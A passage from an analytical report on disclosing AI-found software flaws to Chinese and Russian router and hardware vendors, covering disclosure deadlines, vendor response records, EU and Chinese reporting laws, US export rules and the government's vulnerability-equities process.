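Anthropic has not always kept to its existing 90-day deadline. Garrity noted in June that ten findings had passed it without being published. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding serious reports past the deadline and gave the affected software's maintainers 30 more days. This was considerate of overworked volunteers, but vendors feel less pressure to meet a deadline when they have seen the finder let earlier ones pass.

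OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open-ended in June 2025, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. It expected AI to find more complex flaws, which might take longer to fix properly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI releases ‘Aardvark’ security and patching model* gives a later date, September 2025, and reports that OpenAI stopped committing to strict timelines because they can "pressure developers".

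OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's permission to publish. It may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor does not respond or seems unlikely to act, or if it decides that publishing is in the public interest. It can also inform government cybersecurity agencies. Anthropic instead plans to bring in an outside coordinator when a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, down from 30.

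OpenAI's flexibility about when to publish is probably an advantage for a friendly open-source project, but a Chinese router maker might suspect that politics influenced an American company's case-by-case decisions. A fixed rule that treats Apple and Huawei alike is easier to trust. Thirty days could still be too short for a manufacturer that has to test a patch on dozens of router models, and its customers would bear most of the risk if it missed the deadline.

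### What tool sharing changes

A simple formula helps to compare outside scanning with tool sharing for a single product:

Flaws fixed = present × reachable × found × confirmed × answered × patched

"Present" is the number of flaws in the product. Every other term is a share of the flaws left after the previous step. "Reachable" is the share in code that the searcher can examine, and "found" is the share of those that the model detects. "Confirmed" is the share of found flaws that someone has checked and judged real, so a long review queue lowers it even if the model is almost always right. "Answered" is the share of confirmed flaws that someone at the vendor takes up, and "patched" is the share of those that the vendor fixes.

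Suppose a Chinese router has 400 flaws. The percentages below are invented, but they show how the differences build up.

| Step | Outside scanning | Tool sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 75%, leaving 300 | 100%, leaving 400 |
| Found | 40%, leaving 120 | 50%, leaving 200 |
| Confirmed | 80%, leaving 96 | 90%, leaving 180 |
| Answered | 70%, leaving 67 | 100%, leaving 180 |
| Patched | 50%, leaving 34 | 50%, leaving 90 |

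At every step except patching, giving vendors the tools works better than scanning their software and notifying them, because a vendor has all of the source code, knows the product and doesn't need an outsider to contact it. Its engineers may still have to persuade a manager to delay the next product for a fix.

The assumption of equal patching rates is doubtful. Tool sharing gives the vendor's engineers 180 flaws to fix, compared with 67 from outside scanning. If they have time to fix only 34 in either case, the patching rate under tool sharing will fall to 19 percent. The vendor would then need more engineers, or a model that can write patches its existing engineers trust, more than a longer list of flaws.

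Some evidence suggests that companies can fix flaws quickly in their own code. Claude Security's customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These figures are hard to compare with the 12 percent for open-source reports because they omit the number of flaws found, and some of the 18,000 may have been minor. Anthropic and its business customers can also afford more engineers than most volunteer projects or makers of cheap routers.

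Tool sharing can also lower the first term, the number of flaws present, if the vendor scans new code before releasing it. But the table assumes that the vendor is allowed to have the model and wants to use it. If either assumption is false, tool sharing fixes nothing, while an outsider who sends 67 good reports might still get 34 flaws fixed.

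## Whether vendors in China and Russia answer reports

A good report achieves nothing if nobody at the vendor reads it. In the invented example of the Chinese router, the vendor acts on 70 percent of confirmed flaws, but real vendors tend to act on far more or far fewer. Some Chinese companies have security teams that answer outsiders and publish fixes, while others have ignored reports from different finders for years.

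### Google's success rate

The most encouraging figure comes from Google's Project Zero (2019, updated July 29, 2025). By that update, it had reported 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when it began offering deadline extensions. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension, or 96.9 percent in total. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

Even this figure makes vendors' record look a little better than it is. Without the extensions, the rate would be 84.5 percent. The count also covers only reports labelled "New" or "Fixed". When a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero labels the report "WontFix" and publishes the details, so the total apparently leaves out refusals.

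An outsider scanning cheap routers should expect to do much worse than Project Zero, which mostly studies software from very large companies. Microsoft, Apple and Google received about two-thirds of the team's reports between 2019 and 2021, and all three have permanent security staff and regular update schedules.

Vendors also know that Google will publish the flaws it reports after a deadline. Before Project Zero set deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under the deadlines, one vendor responded 40 percent faster and another released security updates twice as often. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so a less well-known finder might get a slower response from the same company.

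Results are worse for the software inside phone chips, which is more like router firmware. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that within 90 days Samsung patched 46.9 percent of the flaws outsiders reported, and Qualcomm only 19.9 percent. Severe flaws did not get noticeably faster patches. Both companies are large and rich, and neither South Korea, where Samsung is based, nor the United States, where Qualcomm is based, is a rival state.

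### Chinese companies with security teams

No one has systematically measured how often Chinese or Russian vendors answer reports. The closest available data is a count of published flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) covers 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products that were published between October 2025 and September 2026. All but 122 have a CVE. Huawei and ZTE issue CVEs for their own products, as Microsoft and Apple do. But VulDB, an independent database, issued 44 percent of the Chinese firms' CVEs on behalf of researchers.

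After Project Glasswing began, more independent researchers were credited with finding flaws in Chinese products, including flaws that the vendors published themselves. A vendor that credits an outside researcher has presumably read the researcher's report, so these credits are better evidence of how vendors respond than a CVE from VulDB. Such a CVE does not prove that the vendor ignored a report, because the researcher may never have sent one.

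Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported one flaw in a Hikvision product and ten in TP-Link products, and says both companies patched them. TP-Link also worked with academic researchers on fixes for the attacks described in *The IoT Breaches your Household Again* (2024). The researchers tested the fixes and confirmed that the attacks no longer succeeded. Huawei sends its agents and partners notices with advice on each flaw. Xiaomi runs a bug bounty through the American company HackerOne.

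Even a vendor that responds promptly can't make its customers install the patch. In June 2021 an independent researcher told Hikvision about a flaw that gave an intruder full control of its cameras without a password, and Hikvision released a fix that September. Almost a year later the security company CYFIRMA found more than 80,000 cameras online that still lacked the fix.

Makers of industrial routers are harder to judge. After 2018, Cisco Talos examined 13 routers for homes, small offices and industry, and sent their makers 141 reports covering 289 CVEs. The makers included the Chinese companies InHand, Milesight and Robustel. Talos credits every vendor with "several security fixes" but does not say how many flaws remained.

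### Router makers that do not reply

Tenda, a company in Shenzhen that sells cheap home routers worldwide, has a much worse record. It publishes an email address for security reports, offers a key for encrypting them and says it will try to respond within five working days, but it did not follow this process in three well-documented cases.

| Who reported the flaw | First contact | Publication | Tenda's response |
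|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Security Evaluators | January 2020 | July 2020 | None in six months |
| Cisco Talos | April 29, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | None recorded |
| CERT Coordination Center | May 19, 2026 | July 6, 2026 | Confirmed the flaw and reported fixes on July 31, 2026 |

The first case involved five flaws in one router. PortSwigger's *Tenda WiFi router vulnerabilities leave home networks wide open to abuse* reports that Tenda did not answer journalists either. The second case involved a flaw that let anyone crash the router by filling its memory with repeated requests. The timeline in Cisco Talos' *Tenda AC6 V5.0 HTTP Header Parsing denial of service vulnerability* (2025) shows six requests for feedback and no reply.

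The third case was the most serious. CERT Coordination Center's *Tenda firmware (multiple versions) contains hidden authentication backdoor* (2026) describes a second, undocumented password that works with any username and gives full control of the router. The centre, which is based at Carnegie Mellon University and helps people who find flaws contact vendors, wrote that it had been unable to reach Tenda. Twenty-five days after publication, Tenda stated that it had released patched firmware for every affected model.

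Tenda may have been slow to notice the report rather than unwilling to act on it. But it also failed to answer researchers at 360, a Beijing security company, who sent it details of a flaw in its routers in August 2020. That October, the researchers described a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that had spread through this flaw and another, both previously unknown.

Other vendors have left flaws unpatched. The Chinese company Wavlink declined to release a patch after Cisco Talos found 44 flaws in one of its routers, which Talos calls one of the most popular gigabit routers in the United States. Talos also published ten flaws in an industrial router from another Chinese company, Yifan, before any patch existed.

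Totolink's reputation for not answering reports rests on weaker evidence. According to some of its CVE entries from June 2025, which AKAOMA's *totolink CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* reproduces, the finder contacted the vendor early and got no response. This wording is standard in VulDB's entries and does not show whether the message reached the right address. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an October 2025 entry with the same wording about a router from Belkin, an American brand.

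*TORCHLIGHT* (2025) describes a serious flaw in a Samsung video recorder and a report to Samsung that also went unanswered. Samsung had sold its security camera business to another Korean company, Hanwha, a decade earlier, so the report may have gone to a company that no longer made the product. Low hardware prices and small maintenance budgets seem to predict silence better than a vendor's nationality does.

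If a vendor never replies, its "answered" share in the formula for flaws fixed is zero, and a better scanning model can't help. This supports tool sharing less than it seems to, because a company that doesn't read its security mailbox is unlikely to apply for an AI tool or to have engineers free to use one.

### Russian vendors

There is even less evidence about Russian vendors, but two cases are encouraging. In September 2015 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero reported a serious flaw in Kaspersky's antivirus program, and the Moscow company distributed a fix within about a day. On October 1, 2024, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, told Igor Pavlov, the author of 7-Zip, about a flaw in his software. He released a fix 60 days later. Trend Micro had found the flaw because Russian criminal groups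 were already using it against organisations in Ukraine.

Kaspersky and 7-Zip are weak evidence of how a Russian maker of factory controllers would respond to a report, because Kaspersky is a security company and 7-Zip has a single author who is easy to find. The Zero Day Initiative publishes when it reported and disclosed each flaw, so someone could use its archive to calculate a response rate for each country.

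### Experiments with mass notification

Better data exist on whether notifying the owners of insecure websites or machines gets them fixed. When researchers find thousands of these, they can email some of the owners, leave others alone for a while, and compare how many get fixed in each group.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in notifying people about three kinds of security problem: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, servers and routers with gaps in their firewalls, and machines that attackers were using to flood other people's networks with traffic. The team randomly assigned the people responsible for these machines to groups. It emailed some of them directly, with a message that was short, short with a link, or long and detailed. For others, it wrote to their country's official computer emergency team or asked the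 American one to pass the warning on. Li (2019) describes the design in detail in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*.

Long direct emails worked best. Two weeks later, recipients were 2.4 times as likely as the unnotified group to have fixed at least one machine with the firewall gaps, and three times as likely for the control systems. No message made a significant difference for the machines used in flooding attacks. At best, 18 percent of recipients fixed anything, and most of them left other machines exposed. A second email a month later had no effect.

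Asking an official body to forward the warnings often failed. Results for people the American emergency team was supposed to reach were indistinguishable from results for people nobody had contacted, and Li suspects the team never passed the warnings on. Some national teams seem to have forwarded the warnings promptly, while others apparently ignored them.

Translating the emails did not help either. German and Dutch recipients fixed fewer problems when the email was in their own language, and several people said they had suspected fraud because a message from an American university was not in English. Each of these groups had only 29 to 72 recipients. The team also tried Russian, but only for machines used in flooding attacks, and emails about those machines did not work in any language.

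Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, a German group, ran two similar experiments on websites. In January 2016, for *Hey, You Have a Problem*, they divided 44,790 sites among four ways of making contact and a group that was not notified. Most of the sites ran old versions of WordPress, a program for building websites, and needed only an existing update. Another 925 popular sites had flaws that their owners did not know about. In 2017, for *Didn’t You Hear Me?*, they tried six styles of email on about 24,000 sites. Some had old WordPress flaws, and others had accidentally exposed the complete history of their source code.

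| Problem | Year | Fixed without notification | Fixed after notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known WordPress flaws | 2016 | 23.3% | 25.1–26.5% |
| Previously unknown flaws | 2016 | 2.2% | 8.6–16.8% |
| Known WordPress flaws | 2017 | 14.2% | 15.8–17.7% |
| Exposed source code | 2017 | 13.0% | 20.4–25.8% |

Most warnings never reached anyone who could use them. In the first experiment, Stock and colleagues could confirm the arrival of only 5.8 percent of 35,832 reports. About 40 percent of owners who read a report then fixed the problem. In the second experiment, at least 72 percent of those who read the full report about exposed source code fixed the problem. Addresses beginning with "security@", which are meant for such reports, produced the worst results. In the first experiment, 85 percent of emails to them bounced. Digitally signing the emails to prove who had sent them did not improve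 the results, and phone calls, letters and social media looked no more promising.

Trust probably mattered too. Secure Web Applications Group's *Additional Insights on Languages from our NDSS 2018 paper* (2018) breaks down the source code results by language. Up to 50 percent of notified German sites fixed the problem, compared with 20 percent of those not notified. For Russian sites, the figures were up to about 22 percent and 10 percent. The group suggests that Germans knew its institute but Russians didn't, and that English emails were a further obstacle. Germans may also maintain their sites better, since more of their sites fixed the problem without a notification.

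These percentages are not a sound basis for forecasting how vendors will respond. A website owner usually had to install an update or change a setting, while a router maker has to write the patch. But there are far fewer vendors than websites, so whoever runs the scan can look up each one and telephone if necessary. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) lists channels that have developed for reporting flaws to vendors, such as published disclosure policies, bug bounties and the CERT Coordination Center's online platform. The experimenters also couldn't put pressure on website owners, whereas someone who finds a flaw can tell the vendor that they will publish it.

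The reasons that reports failed in the experiments apply to vendors in China and Russia better than the rates do. A Chinese router maker may also have a mailbox that is no longer in use, or staff who mistake an unexpected email from America for fraud. The experiments also show why reaching the vendor rather than its customers is worth the effort. In 2016, nine of the websites shared a faulty component from another company, and a single fix by that company repaired all nine on the same day.

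### Whether customers will force vendors to change

Mieke Eoyang, a former US defence official for cyber policy, expects AI to end this silence. In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, she argues that once strong models are widely available, customers everywhere will find flaws in Chinese products themselves. They will then judge a manufacturer by how openly it deals with those flaws, and one that hides or ignores them will lose sales. She writes that American companies already have bug bounties, disclosure policies and regular security updates, while Chinese companies have not yet built anything similar for the public.

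Eoyang's criticism is wrong as a general description of Chinese companies. Huawei and ZTE publish their own CVEs, Xiaomi pays outside researchers, and even Tenda has a written policy. The criticism fits Tenda's behaviour much better than it fits what the company says on its website, and it would be fair to say that many smaller Chinese manufacturers have a policy but not the staff to carry it out.

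The prediction about customers has some support. In August 2026 Jacob Baines of VulnCheck reported a hidden connection in routers from another Chinese company, Zbtlink. The routers contact a fixed list of servers, and *Maybe the FCC was onto something* (Schenck, 2026) reports that they give whoever answers complete control without a password. Zbtlink denied the accusation but stopped offering its firmware for download while it dealt with the problem, as TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reports. Dunya News' *Chinese router maker suspends sales after researchers uncover security backdoor* (2026) adds that the company suspended sales.

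Tenda's 25 days and Zbtlink's quick reaction suggest that publicity gets vendors to respond, but it is less clear that customers had much to do with it. Both cases involved what looked like a deliberate backdoor, which newspapers can explain easily and which attracts far more attention than an ordinary memory error. Tenda had ignored researchers since at least 2020, yet in 2025 Talos still described its router as extremely popular. Wavlink refused to patch 44 flaws in a product that was also a bestseller. People who buy a cheap router mostly look at the price, and few will run an AI model on it.

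Many buyers also don't know who made their equipment. Baines (2026), in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, traced Zbtlink's hardware to brands in the United States, Canada, Australia, the Philippines, Germany and Russia. He bought one of these routers on Amazon from a small company in New York. A disappointed customer would see an American brand on the router and punish that company instead of Zbtlink. Eoyang's argument is more convincing for banks, telephone companies and other large buyers, which can test equipment before they order it and write security terms into the contract.

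American policy now works against the mechanism she describes. In spring 2026 the US communications regulator banned new foreign-made routers, although Schenck notes that stores may still sell older models. A manufacturer that can't sell new routers in the United States has less to gain from maintaining its older ones. Eoyang opposes such broad bans, mainly because they raise costs without making anyone safer.

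### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The law may put more pressure on vendors than their customers do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that companies sell in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. It takes effect in stages, and only some of its duties apply as of December 2026.

Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more detail within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. This duty also covers products that were on sale before the law. An ordinary private report does not trigger it, because most flaws a scanner finds are not yet in use. But if the report contains evidence of real attacks, the manufacturer can no longer claim not to know about them.

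The duties that matter most to people scanning for flaws start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide an address for reporting flaws, follow a coordinated disclosure policy, fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. From the same date, they can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ignoring someone who reports a flaw for six months, as Tenda did in 2020, would then be hard to defend.

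A regulator in Germany will struggle to collect a fine from a small company in Shenzhen. It can act more easily against the importer, who must check that the manufacturer has met its obligations and may not sell products that fail this check. The law will therefore work better on brands with regular European distributors than on routers that buyers order directly from China. It gives regulators little leverage over Russian vendors that have already lost most of their European business.

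Britain has had a narrower law since April 2024. Companies that sell connected consumer products there must publish a way to report flaws and say when a finder can expect an answer. They do not have to fix the flaws, which may be one reason a company can have a good disclosure page and a poor record.

### Writing to a sanctioned company

An American scanner may lawfully send reports to most Chinese router makers. US export rules restrict information about developing hacking software, but since March 2022 they have excluded "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The exclusion covers information, so a scanner that wanted to attach an attack program would have to check the rules on software separately.

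The 2022 exclusion does not settle whether Americans can report flaws without a licence to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. For most of these companies, the requirement covers even ordinary technical information. Huawei was added to the list in 2019, but since August 2020 a specific exception has allowed Americans to tell it about flaws in its products as part of security research that is critical to existing, working networks and equipment. The exception might not cover a report on a product that Huawei has not yet released.

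Hikvision and its competitor Dahua joined the list later in 2019 without such an exception. Information that is already public falls outside the export rules, but publishing a flaw to be allowed to report it would defeat the purpose. A careful company would ask the Commerce Department for a licence or written advice. The same applies to Kaspersky, which the department listed in 2024.

Treasury sanctions are stricter. They forbid Americans to provide services to blocked companies, such as the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, which the Treasury sanctioned in 2021. An exemption for informational materials generally covers works that already exist, so it may not cover a report written for one recipient. Helping the company test a patch would look even more like a service.

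Huawei, Hikvision and Kaspersky all have teams that handle outside reports. The US government has thus made it harder for Americans to write to some of the companies most likely to answer than to many unrestricted companies that won't. An explicit exception for vulnerability reports, like the one for Huawei but covering every listed company, would remove much of this problem with little downside, since the vendor learns only about mistakes in its own product.

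### When the vendor stays silent

A scanner that gets no reply can first look for someone else to tell. The importer or the company whose brand is on the box may have a contact at the factory, and an internet provider that supplies the router to its customers has more influence with the manufacturer than a researcher does. If the flaw is in a component, the scanner can write to whoever maintains it. The Tenda flaw that Talos found, for example, was in code from GoAhead, a small web server that many other devices contain. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center may also help, although it could not reach Tenda either.

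If all this fails, the scanner has to decide whether to publish. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports typically describe only one of the several parts an attack needs. Anyone skilled enough to build the other parts could probably have found another way in, and a patch usually arrives soon after the missed deadline.

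Little of this applies to a cheap router. Attackers could use Tenda's hidden password without any other flaw, and nobody could know in July that a patch would come within weeks. CERT Coordination Center's *Tenda N300 Wi-Fi 4G LTE Router 4G03 Pro impacted by vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a flaw that gives attackers full control of two other Tenda products and had no fix at publication. Most owners will never read such a notice, so their routers stay unchanged while more attackers learn of the flaw.

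Users are also at risk when a flaw is kept quiet. According to 360, the botnet it described in 2020 had been spreading through Tenda routers since November 2019, using a flaw that became public only in July 2020. During those eight months, Tenda ignored the people trying to report the flaw.

A sensible compromise is to publish what defenders need and hold back what mainly helps attackers. The CERT Coordination Center told Tenda's users to turn off remote management, which stops strangers on the internet from reaching the login page. Talos releases detection rules for Snort, a free program that watches network traffic for attacks, though companies and internet providers are far more likely to use it than households. A notice can also name the affected device models and recommend replacing them. Withholding the details delays attackers only for a limited time, because anyone with a good AI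 model and the firmware can now search for the flaw, using the notice as a starting point.

AI makes it harder to decide whether to publish, because it can find many more flaws. Talos had one flaw to publish in August 2025, but a model might find a hundred in the same router. Publishing them all would give attackers many ways into a device that nobody is repairing. A scanner could avoid this by sending a new vendor two or three serious reports and waiting for a reply before searching further. If the vendor didn't reply, the scanner could warn users about the product and spend the rest of its budget on a vendor that answers.

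## Who learns of a flaw before it is fixed

A Chinese router maker that receives a trial report from a scanner has two days under Chinese law to tell a government ministry about the flaw. Other people may have known of the flaw before the report went out. Until users install a fix, anyone who knows of the flaw could exploit it or tell others about it.

| Who | How they learn | With outside scanning | With tool sharing |
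|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its model finds the flaw, or it keeps records of the vendor's scan | Before the vendor | With the vendor, unless the vendor runs the model itself |
| Triage firms | They check the finding | Usually before the vendor | Not normally |
| US government | Someone tells it, or it finds the flaw itself | At any time | At any time |
| Vendor | It receives a report or runs a scan | When the report arrives | When its scan finishes |
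| Chinese government | The vendor must tell it | Within two days of the vendor | Within two days of the vendor |
| Everyone else | They find the flaw themselves or study the fix | At any time, most easily after the fix | At any time, most easily after the fix |

### China's 48-hour rule

China has the best-documented law requiring companies to tell the state about flaws, though Russian companies also have their own country's security services to worry about. In July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on flaws in "network products", both hardware and software. Since September 1, 2021, makers of these products have had two days to report any flaw to a platform run by the industry ministry. The report gives the product's name, model and version, and describes the flaw and the harm it could do. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal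 guide, treats the two-day limit as current law. The EU's 24-hour rule is much narrower because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

Under the Chinese rule, a vendor that finds flaws in its own software with an AI model cannot keep them to itself. Some early summaries gave the impression that the rule covers only flaws that outsiders report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, for example, describes a duty to share "all vulnerability reports".

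The wording is broader than that. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, translates the trigger as "upon discovering or being informed of" a flaw, and Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, translate it as "upon detection or becoming aware". Both versions cover a company that finds a flaw by scanning its own router. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also count the time for reporting from discovery. They know of at least one foreign company that sends the ministry flaws it found itself. Sharing the tools therefore exposes a vendor's flaws to the Chinese state just as outside scanning does.

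The rule is less clear about a model's unchecked output. Companies must verify suspected flaws, so a vendor with 500 candidate findings could argue that the two days start only when an engineer confirms one. The rule also concerns flaws in products that a company provides to others, so a mistake that the vendor catches before release is arguably outside it, which gives tool sharing a further advantage.

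The fines are modest. A company that refuses to correct a breach faces 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000, and the manager responsible faces up to 100,000 yuan. But the ministry can penalize companies in other ways. In late 2021 a member of Alibaba Cloud's security team found a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used software library, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it as well, even though Log4j was not Alibaba's product.

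According to Duan and Xie, researchers also must not publish a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it unless the authorities agree, and must not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shenzhen who finds a flaw in a local router is therefore not allowed to send it to an American coordinator, although an American company can write to a vendor in Shenzhen. An organization that scans software and has staff in China would also have trouble keeping to a fixed publication deadline, such as 90 days, because publishing an unpatched flaw could put those staff in breach of the rule.

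### How long the state knows before users are safe

Suppose a scanner's report reaches a Chinese vendor on day 0. The vendor tells the ministry on day 2 and releases a fix on day 90, which its customers install on day 120. The state then knows of the flaw 88 days before a fix exists and 118 days before customers are protected.

| Case | State learns | Fix released | Users install it | State's lead over the fix | State's lead over installation |
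|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner reports the flaw, vendor takes 90 days | Day 2 | Day 90 | Day 120 | 88 days | 118 days |
| Scanner reports the flaw, vendor takes 30 days | Day 2 | Day 30 | Day 60 | 28 days | 58 days |
| Vendor finds the flaw itself and takes 14 days | Day 2 | Day 14 | Day 44 | 12 days | 42 days |

The lead depends on how fast the vendor works and how fast its customers update. Who found the flaw doesn't in itself affect the lead, although a vendor with a model that also writes patches might work faster.

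Flaws that the vendor never fixes are worse, because the state's lead on them never ends. In the invented example of a router with 400 flaws, outside scanning led the vendor to take up 67 and fix 34, which would leave the ministry with a list of 33 that still work. Tool sharing led to 180 confirmed flaws and 90 fixes, which would leave the ministry with 90. Tool sharing therefore gets more flaws fixed, but it also leaves the state with more that still work.

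This is a good reason to send reports slowly. Suppose a vendor can fix ten flaws a month and receives 60 on the same day. The ministry knows of all 60 by day 2, and the last ten stay open for six months, so the state knows of a flaw for an average of 103 days before it is fixed. If the scanner sends ten a month instead, that falls to 28 days for each flaw, and the vendor still finishes in six months. The scanner has to hold the remaining flaws for longer, and someone else could find them in the meantime, but that could happen just as easily while they waited in the vendor's queue.

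Reports about shared code need more care, because the ministry can learn from them about flaws in other companies' products. If an engineer finds an old nginx flaw and writes to Alibaba, whose Tengine server contains the same code, Alibaba has two days to report it to the ministry. The ministry would then know of a flaw in nginx, which F5 maintains and a large share of the world's websites run. Garrigues, a law firm, notes that the rule also requires a vendor to notify the supplier of a faulty component immediately, so F5 would hear about the flaw too, but it would still need time to write a patch. It would be safer to tell F5 first and Alibaba shortly before F5's patch comes out, although Tengine's users would probably get their patch later.

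### Who receives the filings

Cary and Del Rosso traced what happens to a filing from the ministry's regulations, membership lists and procurement documents. The industry ministry must share it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a flaw database of its own and gives selected organisations access, so that they can build defences for their customers. These organisations include:

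- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor with a connection to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attack as well as defence

The evidence that such organisations can get the reports is fairly strong, but the evidence about what they do with them is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso show that bodies with offensive missions have access. They don't show that state hackers use these particular reports, though that is a reasonable inference. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* goes further and presents it as a finding of the Atlantic Council that the government shares the flaws with state hackers.

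Much of the support for it comes from a different database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that serious flaws were being held back from the database while Chinese hackers used them. The database's monthly reports stop in the month those findings came out, and the ministry removed the historical data from its website. By 2023, 151 companies were supplying the database with flaws. Their membership terms imply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the intelligence ministry exploits flaws that people submit to the government.

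A leak from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, supports the same conclusion. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a chat in which employees discussed a request to the police ministry for previously unknown flaws that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. In 2022 Microsoft also reported that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rule a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that early fears had come true. But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and none of this evidence shows a specific flaw going from a vendor's filing to an attack.

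CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the ministry had been passing reports to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared there once patches were released. A foreign company that complied with the rule told them that it received no information in return about flaws other people had found in its products, while reports from Chinese researchers fell sharply.

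The system may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read the filings, they can write rules to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso think this would be a significant advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm that the companies have this access.

Beijing gains more from an American scan if it could not have found the same flaws itself. GPT-6 Sol found about nine times as many flaws as GLM-5.3 in core Windows programs. If the difference is similar for routers, the American reports would include many flaws that Chinese models miss. Foreign owners of Chinese equipment would be most at risk, because a spy could get in through a flaw in an exported router without the vendor having to build a backdoor that somebody might later discover.

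### The American secrecy process

The United States does not require companies to tell the government about flaws, but it has a procedure for flaws the government itself learns of, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the current version.

In outline, the process starts when an agency learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known and sends a description to a secretariat. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, fills that role, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw give their views. If they disagree, a board with members from across the government decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw for spying and law enforcement.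 The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the same flaw, and how useful the flaw would be. The policy favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

That balance could favor withholding a flaw from a Chinese vendor. Millions of Americans benefit when a flaw in Windows is fixed, but almost none do when the product sells only in China, and the flaw's value for spying may be high. The board doesn't publish its decisions. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

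The process binds only government departments and agencies. Anthropic can report a flaw it finds in a Chinese router without consulting the board, and the policy gives the board no power to order Anthropic to keep quiet. If Anthropic tells an agency about the flaw, the process does cover that agency, but the policy has gaps. It treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so an agency that hears of a flaw after a scanner has reported it to the vendor could apparently use it throughout the disclosure window without any review. A confidentiality agreement with a private company can also limit what the government discloses.

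Government agencies could learn of a flaw in several ways. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* lists the Pentagon among the members of Project Glasswing. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that the terms Anthropic relaxed in May let members share findings with government agencies. *Policy Pulse* also describes a presidential order in June that set up a clearing house for AI-found flaws with the NSA's involvement. Companies use these channels by choice, whereas the Chinese rule compels every vendor, though this difference may not reassure vendors in China.

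### Anthropic and the NSA

In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had done so after the company tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). The Pentagon has since confirmed that it uses Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems.

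Anthropic also helped US agencies test Mythos on classified systems, where it found flaws, according to an unnamed official cited in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had already told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

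The report that matters most to a Chinese vendor is a Financial Times story from June, which said that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency, reportedly to guide its use of the model and adapt it to particular tasks. Ferreira (2026) summarizes the story in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. TechSpot adds that it is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations, or whether the NSA has used Mythos in an active campaign at all. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* mentions networks in China and Iran as possible targets.

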